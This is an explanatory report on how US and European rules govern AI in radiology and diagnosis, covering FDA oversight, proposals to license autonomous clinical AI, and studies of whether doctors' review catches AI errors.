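To perform mammography lawfully, a facility needs a certificate from the FDA or a state acting for it, and it must first be accredited by an FDA-approved body. The American College of Radiology (ACR) is the main accrediting body, alongside a few state programmes. Its reviewers examine sample mammograms from each facility for problems such as poor positioning or blurring, and check images of a test object that imitates breast tissue. Government inspectors also visit the facilities, separately from the ACR's review.

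This gives the ACR more power over mammography than it has over AI or other scans. A mammography facility that loses its accreditation may have to stop work, while a supplier of CT scans may lose Medicare payments. But the ACR has less freedom to choose the standards for mammography, because Congress and the FDA set the minimum. Unusually, the Act also lets the FDA regulate how doctors practise, not only the products they use. It shows that Congress can require qualified readers nationwide, and that such a requirement can be hard to relax if the technology improves.

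### Software that advises doctors

A doctor's involvement can also take software outside the FDA's control. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision-support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about their patients. To be excluded, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images.

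The FDA revised its guidance on these exclusions on 6 January 2026, but the main rule for radiology did not change. According to the American College of Radiology, the FDA still oversees software that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations, whether or not a radiologist can check its reasoning. It also still oversees online services that interpret images directly for consumers.

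The guidance is more lenient toward software that works from text. A program that reads a patient's notes, compares them with clinical guidelines and recommends a single appropriate option may be exempt if a doctor reviews the recommendation and the program meets the other criteria. The exemption assumes that doctors check the recommendations. A doctor who accepts every suggestion provides little protection, and the FDA may never have reviewed the software.

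General chatbots also fall outside the FDA's current oversight, even though a patient can upload a scan to one and ask what it shows. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Because the FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for, the maker of a general chatbot may avoid regulation by not offering it as a diagnostic tool.

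### Software that drafts radiology reports

The January guidance also helps explain which report-writing tools the FDA regulates. A tool that only tidies up the findings a radiologist has dictated may be exempt because it doesn't analyse the image. That reason doesn't apply to a tool that generates findings from an X-ray, since it has to interpret the image.

Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary text for the radiologist's report, is of this second kind. In June 2026 the company announced that the FDA had granted First Read a breakthrough device designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

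The FDA gives that designation to products that might treat or diagnose serious conditions more effectively than existing ones. The company gets more contact with FDA staff and priority when it applies. The designation is not a clearance, however, and Aidoc still has to show that First Read is safe and effective before selling it.

Harrison.ai received the same designation for its own report-drafting software in November 2026. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the FDA has not cleared the software and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have been authorized for sale. That share could rise, since some of the others are recent and may still be authorized.

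Harrison.ai also reports that radiologists in a pilot study finished their reports 49% faster with a draft. In a separate internal test, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The results are promising, but the FDA would also need to know how often radiologists accept mistakes in a draft. Harrison.ai intends radiologists to review, edit and approve every report, so the product's intended use would still include a doctor.

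The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. It has, however, cleared conventional products that use foundation models. One is DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). It produces the same kind of output as older detection software, so the FDA can review it as computer-aided detection (CADe). Free-text reports are harder to test because they can be wrong in many more ways than a mark on an image.

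In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices. One idea is to assess their competence, drawing on "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A company would first test the software's knowledge and safety on standard sets of problems, then confirm the results with real patients' data, perhaps by running the software in a hospital without letting it affect care. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that device makers already do essentially the same testing under other names.

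The FDA also suggests judging risk by how serious an error would be and how independently the software acts. Lenz lists four levels of independence, from giving information to acting unsupervised. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether software poses different risks when generalists use it instead of specialists. For example, a family doctor may have to trust much of a draft report that a radiologist could check against the X-ray.

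The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is doubtful, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade for other devices.

None of this is policy yet. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is not draft guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The FDA had received hundreds of comments on it by the October deadline, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

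The FDA may well decide on a report-drafting product before then. The agency accepted the first plans for future changes to AI devices in 2020, years before it issued guidance on them, according to Covington. No existing device type clearly covers software that drafts a whole report, so the first successful product will probably need a De Novo request. The FDA would then have to decide who may use such software and what a doctor must do with the draft. Later companies would have good reason to copy those terms.

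## The case for AI diagnosis without a doctor's signature

Almost every rule described so far requires a doctor between the software and the patient. Some writers want to drop that requirement wherever AI working alone does better than a doctor, because a doctor's review would then harm patients. Others would let AI work independently once it had earned a licence, much as a newly qualified doctor does. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy expert and former White House adviser, has backed both arguments, but someone could accept that doctors sometimes spoil good AI results and still oppose licensing software.

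### When a doctor's review does harm

In August 2026 JAMA, the AMA's journal, published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" by Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that large language models already outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

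Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors tends to make the results worse. Their case for removing the doctor needs this claim because, even if AI is better, a doctor and AI together might still do better than AI alone. Their evidence is mainly reviews of experiments that compared doctors, AI and the two together.

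A doctor's review can make the results less accurate even if the doctor catches most of the software's mistakes. Suppose software reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, and the reviewing doctor catches three of the five errors. If the doctor also wrongly overrules six of the 95 correct readings, the total falls to 92. As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct readings to wrongly overrule. But this count treats all mistakes as equal. If the doctor caught three missed clots and added six false alarms, the patients might still be better off.

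The article gives two reasons why doctors might be poor reviewers. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is deskilling. Doctors who rely on AI may lose the ability to do the task themselves, as researchers have already seen among specialists who use AI during colonoscopies. The radiology societies worry about automation bias, the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which doctors accept the software's advice too readily. A doctor who accepts all of it doesn't make the software less accurate, but adds cost and delay with no benefit.

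Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years afterwards a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone. By 2017 the computer alone was better than the best human-computer teams. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, while experts can disagree about a diagnosis for years.

Three of the four authors have financial ties to companies or funds that could gain from less human review. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary care company. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, an opinion piece hostile to the article.

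The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder. They also acknowledge that language models behave unpredictably when testers try to provoke errors, and that much of medicine is physical work that robots cannot yet do alone.

### What critics of the JAMA article say

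The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). Many patients would probably say no, which is a reason to offer them a choice but doesn't answer the claim about accuracy.

Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts more of the argument. He agrees that AI often does better than doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case than when it received a written clinical summary.

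*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life", a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, into a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would not have made that mistake. This is a fair criticism, although real patients play down their symptoms too.

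The dispute matters less for imaging, because software that reads a CT scan receives the same images as the radiologist. The software may still lack the patient's history, which is one reason radiologists give for reading every scan.

Wachter also finds the JAMA article too optimistic about technology because it neglects what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doctors involved leads to deaths, since doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare it with letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than driverless Waymo cars would. The comparison depends on evidence that AI diagnosis is safer without a doctor, and for most diagnostic tasks nobody has evidence from ordinary use comparable to that for driverless cars.

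In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that doing better on a measurable task doesn't always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed. The AI in that trial advised clinicians, so we can't tell from it what AI would achieve alone, but the result shows why a developer who wants to remove the doctor should measure patients' outcomes as well as the software's accuracy.

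Parsons and Rodman, doctors at the University of Virginia and Harvard, separate diagnosis from treatment. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). On this view, software could perhaps issue a finding alone if a doctor still decided what to do about it. Radiology already works somewhat like this, since the radiologist reports the finding and another doctor treats the patient.

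The JAMA argument is that review should end where AI is "consistently superior". Its biggest gap is practical, because someone has to decide when AI meets that standard, for which patients and on what evidence. A company selling the software shouldn't make that decision alone, and licensing proposals are attempts to assign it.

### Supervising software like a nurse practitioner

Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, can diagnose and prescribe. Some states let them work independently, others require an agreement with a doctor, and the strictest require a doctor's supervision. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) takes the rules of Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida as examples of the three approaches and adapts them to AI.

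The FDA would assign each autonomous product to one of three levels during review. Low-risk products could work independently. A product at the collaborative level would need a written protocol with at least one doctor who works at the practice, specialises in the relevant field and has trained to oversee the software. The protocol would state which functions are switched on and how the doctor checks them. At the supervisory level, a doctor would review every decision before it took effect.

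Their example is software that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the doctor might check every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under supervision, the doctor would check them all. Utah's prescription pilot has a similar range of review, but the state moves the company from one stage to the next.

Morrell and colleagues suggest basing the minimum level of oversight on an international risk scale. Software that diagnoses a non-serious condition could work independently, software for a serious condition would need at least a collaborative protocol, and software for a critical condition would always need supervision. A blood clot in the lungs is critical, so a doctor would have to confirm every result in the chest case described earlier, however accurate the software became. Under the JAMA article's rule, by contrast, only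 relative accuracy counts.

They have good reasons for wanting a doctor nearby. By an FDA estimate they cite, people report only about 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices, and patients are less able than doctors to notice a wrong diagnosis. They also cite a review of studies finding that independent nurse practitioners improved access to care without lowering its quality. That is weak evidence about software, because nurses, like doctors, can see that a patient looks ill.

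### Giving the software its own licence

Under the Morrell design, the FDA still authorises a product. Bressman and colleagues would go further and license the AI itself. They start from the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The bill concerns prescribing, so it would not by itself let software issue a diagnosis. Bressman and colleagues think independent practice "may still be a stretch", and they want a way to supervise the language models clinicians already use.

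The proposed licensing model follows the stages of a medical career, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first take "AI national board examinations", which would test each skill it is said to have. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, as doctors do in residency. The licence would list what the AI may do, for which patients and how independently. A hospital's AI committee could then allow all or some of those tasks, much as hospitals decide which operations a surgeon may perform.

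Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to issue the licences. Existing bodies could also share the work, with the FDA assessing products before use and state medical boards handling discipline. A developer would then not have to apply separately in 50 states.

Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a related design in JAMA in April 2026. They define autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, and they argue that the shortage of doctors creates an urgent demand for it (IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026)). Bergman told Penn LDI that AI could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors by replacing part of their work, but not by only helping them work faster.

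His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to qualify, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for certain tasks in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. It would pass serious or unusual cases to a human.

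Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by developers' fees. The office's certificate would bind the states, but they would keep control of supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. Even a licensed product would need local validation. Bergman draws this lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system.

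### A model bill for state legislatures

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a bill that states could pass without waiting for Congress. The August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to provide care through AI. A fully autonomous service could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human reviewing each case. The institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, and that waiting for certainty leaves patients in areas without doctors untreated.

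A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years. To get a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human in the same or a similar specialty. During the provisional period, the state could limit the number of patients or require doctors to review early cases. But the company could treat a patient outside those limits if the patient consented, a doctor provided a referral or statement, and the patient lived in an area short of health professionals or met another test of need. Such areas may benefit most from the service, but they have the fewest doctors to notice its mistakes.

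The state agency would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needed a full ethics review. If the agency missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days after swearing that it met the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could let software treat patients before anyone had assessed it.

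The bill would also make restrictions hard to adopt. Under the Cicero Institute's earlier text, *The AI Medical Services Act*, an independent board of 11 members, only one of whom had to be a physician, issued the licences. The August version has a nine-member advisory board and leaves licensing to the head of the state's licensing division. In both, a rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs written evidence of a risk to patients and a two-thirds vote of the board, so four members could block it. Both boards reserve four seats for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI and hospital administration, and they alone could block a restriction that every clinician supported.

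The August bill would also reduce medical boards' power by barring other licensing boards from restricting reliance on a licensed AI service. A medical board that followed the FSMB's policy and disciplined a doctor for accepting such a service's diagnosis without thinking might break state law.

The bill may change less for scans than it seems to. It describes autonomous AI as a professional service instead of a federally regulated device, but a state can't remove the FDA's authority by relabelling it, and the bill does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits. A company whose software reads X-rays would probably still need the FDA's permission. If it had clearance for that use, it would automatically be eligible for one class of state licence.

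In 2026, legislators in Idaho and Iowa considered bills to license autonomous AI providers (PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*). Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the Cicero Institute's bill failed in both states and that the institute posted another revision in September.

### How the designs compare

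| | Morrell and colleagues | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | None beyond FDA review | Tests for each skill | USMLE and any relevant specialty exams, at or above the human median | No set exam; state benchmarks based on a prudent human |
| Supervised practice | Depends on level set by the FDA | Pilot at an accredited centre | Set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Two provisional years; review by doctors optional for the state |
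| Scope | Uses the FDA permits; doctors can switch functions off | Listed tasks, patients and autonomy; hospitals can narrow them | Defined tasks in one setting | Tasks the company has validated, within its class of licence |
| Retesting | After an unplanned change that creates a new intended use | Every year | Renewal every one or two years, with monitoring | Annual performance reports |
| Discipline | Withdrawal of the protocol or of a doctor's right to oversee AI | Probation, ordered fixes, suspension or revocation, with a public record | Enforcement by states | Fines, probation, suspension or revocation |
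| Liability | Probably developer and institution if AI works independently | Clinician and institution for high-risk or restricted uses; developer for more autonomous, low-risk ones | "Real responsibility" on the institution using it | Licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period |

Bressman and colleagues have the most complete plan for disciplining AI models. Their public database would let a hospital in Ohio learn that a board in Texas had put a model on probation. Morrell and colleagues focus on the doctor who oversees the software, an approach that is easier for a medical board but does less to fix a faulty product.

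The Cicero bill offers companies the most certainty and patients some real protections, including compulsory malpractice insurance and a ban on advertising during care. It also requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their software for two years, so that investigators can replay a decision. But this requirement covers only the parts a company can access, and the bill exempts closed general-purpose language models from other suppliers, which many medical chatbots probably depend on. Two years may also be too short for a missed tumour to be discovered.

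### Can a licence work for software?

An exam written for people tests what people tend to get wrong. Examiners needn't ask whether an X-ray is upside down or belongs to a child, because a person who passes can be expected to notice. Software may answer the hard questions correctly but fail on images from a slightly different scanner. Leading language models can probably already beat the median human score on the USMLE, so Bergman's first requirement may exclude few of them, and the supervised period would have to identify most of the unfit ones. Bressman's tests are more promising because their designers could choose questions that expose how software fails.

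The USMLE also makes little sense for narrow products such as IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test that has no need to answer questions about kidney disease. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) say that existing rules can adequately regulate many single-purpose tools. They see more value in licensing generative AI, which has many uses and can make errors resembling human lapses of judgement.

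Scale is a harder problem. A careless doctor harms her own patients, but one licensed model could work in thousands of clinics at once. If an update made it miss one more serious case per 1,000 patients, it would miss 1,000 more in a million patients. Limits on where a model may work, such as Bergman's licence for one setting or Bressman's hospital privileges, would slow its spread. A shared fault is at least easy to trace, as with automated blood results. But a board might hesitate to suspend a model if hundreds of clinics had no doctors to take over.

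A company can replace a model overnight, much faster than a doctor changes, so a licence may end up covering a different system from the one that was tested. Under the Morrell design, the FDA would reassess learning software only if an unplanned change also gave it a new intended use, so an update that made it less accurate could escape reassessment. Annual tests could leave a bad version in use for months. Repeating the tests before each significant update would be an obvious improvement. Software can retake them with little effort, so it can be examined far more often than a doctor could. Developers would need to keep some of the questions out of the software's training data, or good scores would mean little.

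Someone would also need the skills to run these tests. Rittenberg and colleagues call the licensing proposal a "clever thought experiment" and doubt whether boards' experience with clinicians would carry over to AI. They expect a central regulator would still have to check each model for potential harm before use. Morrell and colleagues had already wondered whether state boards would want the job or be able to do it. As an alternative, they suggested that Medicare pay for autonomous AI only when practices follow the oversight rules.

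A federal office with its own engineers, as Bergman proposes, seems better than fifty state boards, which would struggle to hire enough specialists and would often be examining the same few models. But Congress would have to create that office, while states can act now. Bressman warned that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards themselves "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

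Rittenberg and colleagues also call responsibility for AI's decisions, and liability for its errors, a "thorny question". A regulator can revoke a licence, but licensing doesn't recreate the personal stake of a doctor whose career depends on her judgement. Under the Cicero bill, autonomous services must appoint a doctor as medical director, but the appointment alone does not make that doctor liable for what the AI does.

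### Autonomous reading in Europe

Europe has taken a narrower approach, in which a company seeks certification for software that handles only normal images and sends anything that might be abnormal to a doctor. Most people who attend screening are healthy, so normal images take up much of a radiologist's time.

ChestLink, Oxipit's chest X-ray tool, is already cleared for use in the EU and works without a doctor's signature. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an article in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology*, credits it with 99.9% sensitivity, which means it would wrongly clear about one in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. The article nevertheless argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors, and that attempts at clinical autonomy have revealed fundamental limitations.

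Software can have high sensitivity and still save a hospital little work. A program that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would miss no disease but save no work. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 are normal, and the software clears a quarter of the normal ones. Radiologists would still read 900. The developer could set the software to clear more, but it would usually miss more disease. A hospital therefore needs to know both the share of X-rays the software clears and the number of sick patients among them.

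In September 2026 Vara, which makes AI for breast screening, obtained certification covering normal mammograms. A given error rate would matter more in breast screening than in many other tests, because a woman whose cancer the software missed might not have another mammogram for two years. Such a product would also conflict with the US federal law that requires a physician to interpret every mammogram.

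European certification allows a company to sell a device, but each country makes its own rules on medical practice, including who must sign a report. In a country that requires a doctor to report every X-ray, a hospital that bought ChestLink would still need its radiologists to read the images the software had declared normal.

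## Does a doctor's review catch the AI's mistakes?

A doctor's sign-off protects patients from the software's errors only if the doctor is right in some of the cases where the software is wrong. The radiology societies rely on doctors to do this, while Emanuel and his co-authors expect the doctor to do more harm than good as the software improves. The FDA has rejected a company's claim that users readily notice faults. Most studies don't settle the matter because they report how accurate doctors are with and without AI, with little detail on the cases where the AI fails.

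### When both make the same mistake

If a doctor reads every scan that the software has read, and accepts every disease it correctly finds, a patient's disease goes undetected only when both of them miss it:

Joint miss rate = AI's miss rate × doctor's miss rate on the cases the AI missed

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a tumour. The software misses 100 of them (10%), and a radiologist working alone would miss 150 (15%). If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she also misses 15% of the 100 patients the software missed, so 15 patients (1.5%) go undiagnosed. But the software may miss faint tumours that she also finds hard to see. If she misses 60 of the 100, then 60 patients (6%) go undiagnosed, four times as many.

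Her overall miss rate could be 15% in both versions. In the second, she would miss 60 of the 100 cases the software missed and only 90 of the other 900. So a hospital can know how accurate its radiologists are without knowing how well they catch the software's mistakes.

Doctors and software miss the same cases partly because some images are hard for both to read. A doctor may also look less carefully after seeing that the software found nothing, which is a form of automation bias. A hospital can try to reduce this bias by changing when and how doctors see the output, but that won't make a faint tumour easier to see.

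### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

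| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

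Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite problem with chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the predictions did not consistently improve it. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent of that judgement, although both were based on the same image. This second mistake is the same as using 15% in the calculation above when the right figure is 60%.

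Newer experiments generally find less harm from wrong AI advice than Dratsch found, at least among experienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the software wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Their result is encouraging, but with so few readers it may be partly due to luck.

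Pathologists also sometimes give up a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in the other 38. About 7% of all assessments therefore went from right to wrong, and on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

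A trial of lung pathology software had a much better result. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those they had clearly adopted the software's mistake. But the software was wrong only 120 times, so these 12 cases make up about one in ten of its errors.

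The harm from automation bias depends on how often the software is wrong and how often doctors follow it when it is. More accurate software therefore reduces this harm even if doctors are no more careful. But it also gives doctors less practice at catching errors, which could make them worse at it.

### Two years with a clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied ordinary practice rather than an experiment. It followed a hospital system while the system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, the condition in the chest case described earlier. The data cover more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists.

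When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. In the other 3%, they reported a clot it had not flagged, so their review was probably catching some of its misses. When it flagged a clot, they agreed 84% of the time. The share of flagged clots they rejected fell with experience, from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

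The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Agreement rates would look the same in either case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patients' mortality, which is reassuring, but a few more missed clots would probably not show up in deaths from all causes.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The largest studies come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram ("double reading"), so researchers can drop one reading and a doctor still looks at each image.

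Sweden's MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, The ASCO Post reports. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Every mammogram in the trial was therefore read by at least one radiologist.

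The trial's final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The paper focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a 12% reduction (HealthDay, 2026). The difference amounts to only about 11 women and could be due to chance. The trial showed that screening with AI was no worse than double reading on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

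Other results favoured the AI more clearly. Screening with AI caught a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8% caught without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with good software can replace two without it. It doesn't show how the software would have performed alone, or how many of its mistakes the radiologists caught. It also has limited relevance to American clinics, where normally only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

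Humans did even more of the reading in Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram. *PRAIM Studie* describes two kinds of help for those who used the AI viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. It also had a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these without further help, and if she saw nothing wrong, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

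Radiologists found more cancers with the AI and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, against 38.3 without it), according to EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Mammography Screening Shows Promising Results in Nationwide Study*. The article also gives an estimate that the AI's "normal" tags could reduce workload by 56.7%, but this came from a later analysis of the data. PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the rest (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

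The safety net is well designed to catch the radiologist's mistakes. The normal tag is riskier because if the software tags a cancer as normal, the radiologist sees the tag before she looks at the image.

Other researchers have used AI as one of the two readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced the second radiologist. The programme found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where readers settle disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the source of that summary, also reports an experiment with AI as the first reader. The second readers' odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one, perhaps because they trusted software less than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised too many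 false alarms at the chosen setting.

One trial came close to testing AI alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested a strategy in which no human reads the mammograms that the software considers low-risk. Among 31,301 women, the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Doctors still read all the other mammograms, so the trial tested autonomy only for the easiest images. ChestLink and Vara's software have European certification for this kind of task.

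### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, did far better than doctors at diagnosing difficult cases. The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another.

The researchers turned 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. The AI or a doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. If the real patient never had a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. A third model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language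 Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They thought eight might be problematic but concluded that none had given away the answer.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Generalist physicians were right in 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

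These differences are large, and they partly answer Wachter's objection that AI does well only when someone has already selected the relevant facts, because MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask. But the gatekeeper replied in clear clinical language, which patients often don't use. It also supplied test results in words, so the study tested reasoning about a case, not the ability to read a scan.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Generalists normally refer baffling cases to specialists, but the study included no specialist teams. Every journal case had a definite diagnosis that was interesting enough to publish, so those cases can't show how often the AI would suspect a rare disease in somebody with a minor illness. A simulation also can't show whether patients would live longer.

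The study's most important limit for judging sign-off is that the doctors worked without the AI. MAI-DxO beat them, but the study did not test what would have happened if they had reviewed its answers. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the journal cases. If doctors with references did as well on those cases as on the others, the AI would have been wrong and the doctors right in about 6% of all cases. To correct those mistakes, the doctors would still have needed to recognise that their own answer was better, without overruling the AI in the many cases where it was right.

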